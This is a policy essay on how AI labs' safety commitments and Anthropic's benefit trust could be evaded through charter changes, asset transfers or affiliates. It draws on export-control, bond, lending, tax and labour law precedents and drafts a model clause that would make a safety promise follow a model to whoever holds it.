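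Under Delaware's default rule, Class F has enough votes to approve reincorporating Anthropic in Nevada. The trust itself would remain under Delaware law, because it has a separate administrative trustee whose job is to keep it there. But its power comes from its share in Anthropic, and a new charter could omit the rights attached to that share. To prevent this, the trust's directors would have to notice the omission and vote against the move.

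Delaware's default rule for dropping PBC status is also a simple majority, so the founders could again win the stockholder vote alone. The trust would still elect most of the board, but its directors would lose their clearest legal reason to put safety before profit.

The directors can provide this protection only if their seats are filled. In early October 2026 one of the trust's four board seats was vacant, according to loops, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tied vote. If the trust's three directors had opposed the other three on a merger, he would have decided it. The vacancy left the trust without the board majority it was entitled to, and the trust itself was responsible for filling the seat.

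### Why the override might make the arrangement more stable

When OpenAI's directors dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023, worried clients and investors asked Anthropic whether the same thing could happen there. Its general counsel, Brian Israel, told them it couldn't, according to TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*. In TheWrap's *After OpenAI's Chaos, Anthropic Has An Opportunity*, a spokesperson said more narrowly that the trust could not remove the chief executive or any other employee.

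The narrower claim is true, but the trust now chooses most of the board, and the board can dismiss a chief executive. The trustees would need two steps to do what OpenAI's directors did in one. Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who spoke with Anthropic while it was designing the trust, told TheWrap that she could see a similar crisis happening at Anthropic.

The override would probably make a crisis like OpenAI's shorter at Anthropic, because an alliance of leaders and staff could win by voting, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to leave. The trustees know this, so they have good reason to talk to the staff before they act, which OpenAI's directors apparently failed to do.

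The people with the votes may also be better suited to hold them than ordinary investors. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* raised the concern that Amazon and Google might hold enough stock to help override the trustees for profit. The partners' Class N stock now has no general vote. The founders have pledged 80% of their equity to charity, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, and an employee's influence depends on a similar pledge. These pledges should weaken the temptation to release a dangerous model for money, but they don't remove it, because the fifth that each founder keeps was worth about $4 billion at the offering price.

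### Why the trust might still be weak

Anthropic's founders and staff hold the power to override the trust, and outside investors can no longer outvote either the founders or the trust. The trust is therefore good protection against a takeover or impatient stockholders, but poor protection if Anthropic's own leaders come to believe they must take a risk that the trustees consider unacceptable.

Anthropic's founders have a strong motive to believe that overriding the trust would be right. Mowshowitz notes that the company's business plan relies on using AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. If the trustees thought a training run of that kind was too dangerous, founders who believed that stopping would give a less careful company the lead could override the trust with a clear conscience. Charitable pledges would do nothing to prevent this. Employees could check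 the founders by refusing to go along, but they work for the founders, and most of them joined because they believed in the company's strategy.

The trust also has few powers to use before a dispute gets that far. Unlike OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, it can't halt a release, and Anthropic only has to consult it about changes to the company's safety policy. Mowshowitz calls it a good governance body rather than an AI safety body. It has been slow to use even its power of appointment. In 2024, AI Lab Watch complained that it had not replaced two trustees who had left months earlier.

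On balance, the trust looks like a serious obstacle to outsiders and a modest one to insiders. Its trustees don't also sit on the board they are supposed to watch, whereas most of the OpenAI nonprofit's directors do. The listing also helps a little. US securities rules require a public company to disclose important changes to its stockholders' rights, so Anthropic could hardly strip the trust of its powers in secret. But those disclosures would not show whether the trustees had privately backed down.

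## Which clauses make a commitment follow the work?

A commitment follows the work most reliably when a company can't transfer the work until the recipient accepts the same commitment. Without that condition, a new company that took over Anthropic's models would have no obligations to Anthropic's trust. Export officials and lenders have spent decades writing rules to stop people from moving things to where a restriction no longer applies. Those rules are much more detailed than anything in an AI safety framework, and people have still found ways around most of them.

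### Control or ownership

An affiliate clause extends a rule to companies related to the one it names, so the drafter has to define "related". The test in California's SB 53 is control, whether direct or through other companies, according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). The Act's definitions don't include one for control, which lawyers usually take to mean the power to direct a company's management, whether through votes, a contract or a right to appoint directors.

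SB 53 counts affiliates' revenue towards its $500 million threshold, so a rich group can't avoid the threshold by putting its lab in a subsidiary with little revenue. But the law's duties apply only to whoever trained the model or started training it. If Lab X trains a model and its sister company Lab Y releases it, Lab Y's revenue may help make Lab X a large developer, even though Lab Y doesn't have to follow a safety framework.

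US export controls use ownership instead. The Entity List names foreign companies that need a special licence to receive American goods and technology. Until 2025 the restrictions applied to a listed company's branches but not to its legally separate subsidiaries. According to the rule that changed this (Federal Register, 2025), listed companies could set up new companies to keep buying, and officials then had to find each one and add it to the list. In September 2025 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which keeps the list, made the restrictions apply automatically to any foreign company at least 50% owned by listed companies.

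The bureau adds listed companies' stakes together. National Law Review's *BIS's 50% Rule* gives the example of two listed companies that own 30% and 20% of another company, which is enough for the restrictions to apply to it. The rule also applies down a chain of companies. If a listed company owns half of company B, and B owns half of company C, the restrictions apply to C, although the listed company's indirect share of C is only a quarter.

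The two tests give different answers for several of the structures that companies actually use:

| Relationship | Control test | 50% ownership test |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's nonprofit, which owns 26% of the company and appoints its directors | Affiliate | Not an affiliate |
| Bosch's charitable foundation, which owns 94% of the equity and has no control rights | Probably not an affiliate | Affiliate |
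| Microsoft, which owns 27% of OpenAI and licenses its models | Probably not an affiliate | Not an affiliate |
| A joint venture that Lab X and an unrelated company own equally | Arguable | Affiliate of both |

An ownership test is easier to check, but companies can see exactly how to avoid it. A company could keep a 49% stake and put its own people on the board. To address this, the bureau treats a large minority stake or shared directors as a "red flag", which obliges an exporter to investigate further but does not automatically trigger the restrictions. It also asked the public whether the threshold should be lower than 50%.

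A safety promise could reasonably cover any company that meets either test. That would include Lab Y and most joint ventures, but not a partner like Microsoft, so an affiliate clause needs to be combined with other clauses.

The US government suspended the export rule from 10 November 2025, six weeks after it took effect, and has since extended the suspension through 10 January 2027. According to Dechert's *A Reprieve, Not a Repeal* (2026), the bureau has neither withdrawn nor revised the rule, which will take effect again after that date unless the bureau acts again.

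### New York's lost transfer clause

New York's legislature briefly had a better rule for the sale of a model. Under the RAISE Act as it first passed (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI safety and education act*, 2025), a buyer who received full intellectual property rights in a frontier model, including the right to resell it, became the "large developer" and took on all the duties, even if the buyer had not trained a model or signed a commitment.

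The clause applied only if the seller kept none of those rights, which made it easy to avoid. Lab X could sell a model to Lab Y but keep the right to use one copy for its own programming. Lab Y would then own almost everything of value without becoming the large developer. Handing over the model would probably have counted as a deployment by Lab X, so Lab X would have needed safeguards. But the clause would not have stopped Lab Y from removing them a month later.

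A small change would have fixed the clause, such as making both companies responsible whenever the seller kept something, but the amendments the governor negotiated removed it. The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, puts the main duties on whoever trained the model, as in California. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) advises that companies that only license, host or deploy other developers' models are not frontier developers.

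The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) still requires a large developer to file a statement with the state about itself and its main owners, and to renew it whenever ownership of the model changes. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day, on top of any other penalty. A New York official should therefore learn that Lab X has sold its model, but the buyer doesn't take on Lab X's framework.

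One phrase in the final law could help the state address a sale between companies in the same group. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2026) counts a "group of persons acting in concert" as a person. If Lab X trains a model so that Lab Y can release it, the state could argue that the two are one developer. No court has considered this argument, because the law does not take effect until January 2027.

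### Sharon Steel and the buyer of what was left

Bondholders face a problem much like the public's. They lend to a company for 20 or 30 years, and during that time it may sell everything it owns. Bond contracts therefore usually contain a successor clause. If the company sells "all or substantially all" of its assets to one buyer, the buyer may take over the debt. If it sells them in any other way and winds up, it has to repay the bondholders.

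UV Industries, an American manufacturer, tested the clause in 1979. It had borrowed at fixed rates between 5⅜% and 9¼%, and market rates had since risen, so anyone who could take over the old debt would be getting cheap money. UV decided to liquidate and sold itself in three parts:

| Sale in 1979 | Buyer | Price | Share of UV's operating profits in 1978 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical equipment business, in March | A subsidiary of Reliance Electric | $345 million | 81% |
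| Most of the oil and gas properties, in October | Tenneco Oil | $135 million | 6% for all of them |
| Brass and mining businesses, with $322 million in cash, in November | Sharon Steel | $518 million | 13% |

Sharon Steel claimed the right to take over UV's cheap debt. It argued that it had bought "all" the assets because it had bought everything UV owned on the day of the purchase. The bondholders' trustees refused to sign the papers and demanded repayment.

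In *Sharon Steel Corporation v. the Chase Manhattan Bank, N.A*, Winter (1982), writing for a federal appeals court, called this argument "a masterpiece of simplicity" and rejected it. He pointed out that if money from earlier sales counted as part of UV's assets, then UV still had all its assets after selling to Sharon, because it had Sharon's money. The words made sense only in light of the clause's purpose. According to Quimbee's *Bank of New York v. Tyco International Group, S.A*, the court held that a company in liquidation could pass on its debts only if the buyer took substantially all the assets the company had when it adopted its liquidation plan. By that measure, Sharon had bought about half of UV's assets by book value, so the debt fell due.

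A useful clause in an AI commitment counts related sales together from the start of the plan. Otherwise, Lab X could transfer its models in March, its chips in October and its researchers in November, and say each time that it had kept most of its business.

But Lab X would have to change two other features of the clause. First, a company can satisfy its bondholders by repaying the debt instead of passing it to the buyer, but a safety promise can't be repaid, so the clause has to block the transfer until the buyer accepts the promise. Second, "substantially all" is the wrong threshold for a model. UV's electrical business made 81% of the profits but was only 44% of the assets by book value, and the gap could be much wider at a lab. American accounting rules generally treat research as a running cost, so a model that cost $1 billion to develop may hardly appear among the lab's assets. The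 promise should attach to the model itself, however small its share of the balance sheet.

Courts don't always require a successor to have received substantially all the assets. In *Niagara Share Corp. v. Fried* (1932), a court treated a wholly owned subsidiary as a "successor" although it had not, because that fitted the spirit of the contract. A lab would be unwise to rely on a court reading its contract so broadly.

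### How J.Crew moved its brand

Lenders often go further than bondholders and restrict where a borrower can move its assets. They divide its subsidiaries into restricted ones, which must follow the loan terms, and unrestricted ones, which don't. Borrowers want some unrestricted subsidiaries to start risky new ventures without asking permission, and lenders limit how much the borrower can put into these subsidiaries.

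In December 2016 J.Crew, an American clothing retailer with about $1.5 billion of term loans, moved most of its rights in its brand to an unrestricted subsidiary in the Cayman Islands. It valued those rights at $250 million, more than the loan terms let it move in one step, so it combined two permissions. The first let J.Crew invest a limited amount in restricted foreign subsidiaries that had not guaranteed the loan. The second let those subsidiaries pass on whatever they had received this way to an unrestricted subsidiary, without a further limit. Each permission looked harmless by itself, but lawyers now call the combination a trapdoor.

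J.Crew used the brand to back new debt, which it exchanged for debt its parent company owed. Most of the original lenders accepted a settlement in 2017. Others sued, and a New York judge dismissed most of their claims the next year.

Lenders then started asking for a "J.Crew blocker", which typically forbids the borrower to transfer important intellectual property to an unrestricted subsidiary. Later borrowers moved value in ways that a clause so worded would not catch:

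| Borrower | What it did | How a lab could copy it |
|---|---|---|
| PetSmart, 2018 | Gave away part of its online business, Chewy, which released Chewy's guarantee because only wholly owned subsidiaries had to give one | Sell 1% of Lab Y to escape a promise covering "wholly owned" companies |
| Envision Healthcare, 2022 | Moved most of its surgery-centre business, rather than intellectual property, to unrestricted subsidiaries | Move the research team when the clause protects only model weights |
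| Pluralsight, 2024 | Moved intellectual property to a restricted subsidiary that had not guaranteed the loan | Move the model to a company that is inside the group but never signed the promise |

Some blockers also barred a borrower from transferring ownership but did not cover exclusive licences, which can be worth almost as much. Others let the borrower decide which property was "material".

Blockers still have some value, since lenders keep demanding them and a borrower that has to find a new route each time bears some cost and risk. But the lenders had expensive lawyers and could put better terms in the next loan, advantages that the public lacks. A safety promise may get only one draft before it matters, so its drafter should start from what the lab must not be able to do and then look for every pair of permissions that would together allow it.

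### Rules against avoidance

Tax authorities long ago gave up trying to foresee every scheme. In 1928 Evelyn Gregory wanted to take valuable shares out of a company she owned without paying tax on a dividend. She set up a new company, had the old one transfer the shares to it, and dissolved the new company six days after creating it. Although she had followed the wording of the law on corporate reorganisations, the US Supreme Court ruled against her in 1935 because the new company had no business purpose and the reorganisation was not the kind the law was meant to cover.

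Congress put the resulting test, called the economic substance test, into statute in 2010. Where it applies, a transaction must meaningfully change the taxpayer's economic position, apart from its effect on federal income tax, and the taxpayer must have a substantial purpose other than saving that tax. A taxpayer who fails loses the tax benefit and usually pays a penalty of 20%, or 40% if they did not disclose the relevant facts.

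Britain's general anti-abuse rule, introduced in 2013, is narrower. It applies when obtaining a tax advantage was one of the main purposes of an arrangement and the arrangement was abusive, meaning that nobody could reasonably regard it as a reasonable way to act under the relevant tax rules. If informed people could disagree about that, the rule does not apply. The tax authority has the burden of proof and must get an opinion from an independent panel before it applies the rule.

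Suppose Lab X moves its model to Lab Y in a country with cheap electricity. The move saves $200 million a year, and Lab Y releases the model without safeguard S. A rule modelled on the American test might not catch this, because the move changed the group's finances and had a substantial purpose besides avoiding S. Under the British test, the outcome would depend on whether anyone could reasonably defend the arrangement. Someone could defend the move, but hardly the decision to drop S, since the savings didn't depend on it. A panel that looked at each step separately could allow the move and still object to dropping S.

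Labour law deals with employers who set up a new company to get rid of a union. If the owner of a unionised firm closes it and reopens under a new name, the National Labor Relations Board, the US agency for union disputes, can treat the new firm as the old one's "alter ego". The Board considers whether the two share owners, managers, equipment, customers and a line of business. An alter ego has to honour the union contract even though it never signed it. Lab Y has the same parent as Lab X and mostly the same engineers, so it looks very much like an alter ego.

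An unrelated employer that takes over the workforce has fewer obligations. In 1967 the security company Burns replaced a rival, Wackenhut, at a Lockheed aircraft plant in California. It hired 27 of Wackenhut's guards and brought in 15 of its own. The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that Burns had to bargain with the guards' union, because most of its guards had come from Wackenhut, but did not have to follow Wackenhut's contract with the union. Burns had never agreed to it, and the court worried that employers would not rescue failing businesses if they had to keep the old labour terms.

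This would be a sensible model for a company that hires most of a lab's researchers. The company might have to discuss the lab's safety promise with its guardian and publish reasons for dropping any of it, but it wouldn't be bound by terms that another company wrote. However, a lab's private promise can't impose this duty on companies that never agreed to it. Labour law can bind Burns only because Congress gave workers a right to bargain and created an agency to enforce it.

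### A new promise for Lab X

Lab X's original promise was that it would not deploy a frontier model that crosses threshold T until safeguard S is in place. Its charter also required the consent of an outside trust before the board could change that sentence. A version that follows the work might read like this:

> (1) Lab X and its parent company promise the Trust that no company in their group will release a Covered Model until safeguard S is in place. (2) The group includes every company that the parent controls or in which group companies together own at least half. (3) A Covered Model is any general-purpose AI model that a group company has built, bought or received, unless tests have ruled out that it crosses threshold T. Adapted copies and models trained on its answers also count. (4) Releasing a model means letting anyone outside the team that builds and tests it use it, or letting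 it act on systems outside its test environment. (5) No group company will give a Covered Model's weights to anyone who has not signed this promise. (6) No group company will help another AI developer take on a third of the group's AI researchers, or half of its training compute, within any 24 months, unless that developer has signed. Help includes granting a licence, selling equipment, taking a payment or giving up a legal claim. (7) An outside company that signs must keep the promise for the weights it receives and for any model that the transferred researchers or computers help to build. (8) Mergers, divisions and conversions count as transfers, and linked steps count as one. A step whose main purpose is to avoid this promise breaks it. An independent panel decides such questions within 30 days and publishes its reasons. (9) Nobody can change this promise without the Trust's consent, and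 the Trust can ask a court to enforce it against anyone who has signed.

The commitment follows the work largely because the parent company signs it. As the owner of both labs, the parent can give Lab Y orders that Lab X can't. Its signature also bars it from training the next model itself without the safeguard. Lab X can't directly bind anyone outside the group, so paragraphs 5 and 6 control what the group may give to outsiders.

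| Exit | What the new text does | What still escapes |
|---|---|---|
| Lab X converts and adopts a new charter | The contract with the Trust continues | A change to which the Trust agrees |
| Lab X gives the model to Lab Y | The parent must make Lab Y keep the promise | Nothing, unless the parent breaks its word |
| Lab X divides into X1 and X2 | X2 must sign before it receives the weights | A sale of the weights in bankruptcy |
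| Lab X moves to another state or country | The contract still binds it | A foreign court may not enforce the contract |
| Lab X calls a release a "preview" | The label doesn't matter | Use by the team that builds the model |
| Lab X calls its tests inconclusive | The model remains covered | Tests that wrongly rule out T |
| A partner or contractor receives the model | It must sign first | Damage from a model that breaks out by accident |
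| A rival licenses the technology and hires the staff | Lab X can't help until the rival signs | Staff who resign without any deal |
| Lab X sells itself in pieces | The pieces count together | A buyer patient enough to wait 24 months, if nobody can show that the steps were linked |
| Lab X buys a company with a dangerous model | The model is covered | Copies that the seller had already given away |

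The staff clause is the weakest part of the new text. California bans nearly all contracts that stop employees from joining a competitor, and paragraph 6 applies only when Lab X helps with the move.

Headcount is also a crude measure. Suppose Lab X has 900 researchers, and the clause applies only if a rival has Lab X's help and hires 300 of them. The 40 who know most about training large models might be more useful to the rival than the next 260. Lowering the threshold to 40 would cover their move, but a big competitor might hire that many in two years through ordinary job advertisements. Lab X could then be unable to sell that competitor a licence for harmless software.

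A lab can transfer know-how without transferring any people or model weights. Lab X could license its training code and research notes to another developer, which could then build a similar model with its own staff. The promise could cover code and notes too, but the more it covers, the harder it is for researchers to publish a paper or work with a university.

The exception for the building team may matter even more. A lab can use a model to design its successor without giving anyone outside the team access to it, and paragraph 4 wouldn't count that as a release. Lab X could close this gap by requiring safeguard S before the model does any research work, but then it couldn't test whether the model is good at research until S was ready.

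Commitments are hardest to protect by contract when a company goes bankrupt. An American court can let a bankrupt company sell assets free of other people's interests in them. It can also let the company abandon a contract, which may leave the Trust with a claim for money that nobody can pay. Congress has made an exception for privacy promises. In 2000 the failed online shop Toysmart tried to sell its customer list, although it had promised in its privacy policy never to share it. Since 2005, a bankrupt company with such a policy generally can't sell personal data in breach of it unless a court approves the sale after an independent review. A similar rule for model weights would need new legislation.

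### Would the clause scare off honest deals?

Lab X's investors would probably object that the new promise is too vague. They might not know whether a joint venture counts as part of the group, or how a panel would view a reorganisation planned for tax reasons. This kind of uncertainty costs money. In the Sharon Steel case, Winter refused to let juries interpret standard bond clauses because their answers would differ, making borrowing more expensive for every company.

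His solution was for courts to give the same words the same meaning everywhere, and labs could make that easier by adopting a common clause. The export bureau used similar reasoning when it chose 50%, a test exporters already knew how to use because the Treasury applied it to sanctions. Even so, the Federal Register notice concedes that checking ownership takes more time than checking a list of names. An exporter who gets it wrong can be liable even after taking care, and one who can't find out who owns a customer must apply for a licence, find an exemption or resolve the doubt before shipping.

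Lab X's buyers could remove the uncertainty more simply by signing the promise. A company that intends to keep safeguard S loses little by signing. The promise mainly deters buyers who want the model without the safeguard, as intended.

An honest buyer may still have good reasons not to sign. It may have a newer safeguard that works better than S, or it may be a cloud provider that stores the weights but has no say in when Lab X releases them. The panel should be able to accept an equivalent safeguard, and a company that only holds the weights on Lab X's instructions should only have to keep them secure and follow those instructions. Paragraph 7 already limits what a large buyer takes on. Without that limit, a company like Microsoft would have to apply Lab X's promise to every model it makes. The general rule on avoidance would still worry some lawyers, but copying the British burden of proof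 would help. The Trust would then have to show that no reasonable person could defend a step, so few ordinary deals would be at risk.

### A promise with nobody on the other side

Lenders can sue because they have a contract. Most safety frameworks are announcements, and a lab that publishes a promise on its website has usually not made a contract with anyone. In that case, no one can enforce even the best successor clause.

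American consumer law offers a partial way around this, because a company that breaks a public promise to its customers may be deceiving them. On that basis, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned Facebook and WhatsApp in an April 2014 letter that both could be breaking the law if WhatsApp stopped honouring its privacy promises after the sale. The letter also said that the companies would need users' express agreement before they could go against those promises in using data WhatsApp had already collected.

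When WhatsApp changed its terms in 2016, it gave existing users only 30 days to opt out. Privacy groups complained to the FTC that failing to opt out is not consent. The FTC is not known to have brought a case over the change. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion over other privacy failures, under an order that also covers WhatsApp. European regulators acted sooner. In 2018 WhatsApp promised Britain's data protection regulator not to share users' data with Facebook until it could do so lawfully under the EU's new privacy rules.

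The FTC's letter shows that a promise without a counterparty can, in principle, bind whoever buys the company that made it. But enforcement depended on an agency that could choose not to act. Consumer law also fits AI safety promises less naturally, because the people they protect may never have been the lab's customers.

SB 53 and the RAISE Act help more directly, since each lets a state attorney general penalise a large developer that doesn't comply with its own framework. If Lab X put its new promise into that framework, selling the weights to a buyer who hadn't signed it would break the law as well as the promise. New York's penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones, which is small compared with the price of a frontier model. Members of the public can't sue under either Act, and neither state could use its Act to make the buyer keep the promise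 if the buyer hadn't trained a frontier model itself.

This is why the new text is a contract with the Trust. The Trust can ask a judge to stop a transfer before it happens, and can sue any buyer who signs. Courts may want evidence that the Trust gave something in return for the promise, so the lawyers should arrange that at the start. Lab X's promise gives the right to seek an injunction to someone neither Lab X nor its buyer appoints, whereas the Ben & Jerry's agreement gave it to the company, which its new owner came to control.

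### Trading the clause away

The more a clause covers, the more the people it restricts will offer to have it removed. The export bureau's 50% rule is the clearest example. China wanted the rule gone, and the United States agreed to suspend it in exchange for China's suspending its restrictions on rare earth mineral exports, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Extends Suspension Of Affiliates Rule Through January 10, 2027* (2026). Only weeks earlier, the bureau had described the rule as necessary for national security. The Treasury secretary announced the suspension in a television interview (ArentFox Schiff, 2025), almost two weeks before the agency that wrote the rule issued its formal notice (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

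Giving up the rule may have been a good bargain for the United States, which needs rare earths and can bring the rule back. But the officials who gave it up were responsible for trade as well as security. J.Crew's lenders faced a similar choice in 2017, and most of them gave up the fight over the brand in exchange for better terms on their loans. New York lost its transfer clause in a negotiation over a whole bill, where no one had the job of defending that clause.

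Lab X's Trust will also get offers to give up clauses. An investor might offer $5 billion for safety research if the Trust drops paragraph 5, and the trustees could sincerely believe that the money would save more lives than the paragraph. If the Trust can use the money for its purposes, an investor could pay to have any clause removed. Lab X could forbid the Trust to accept anything in return for its consent, as Ecosia did with the foundation that holds its veto. The trustees could still agree to a change, but they would have to argue that the change itself would make the public safer.
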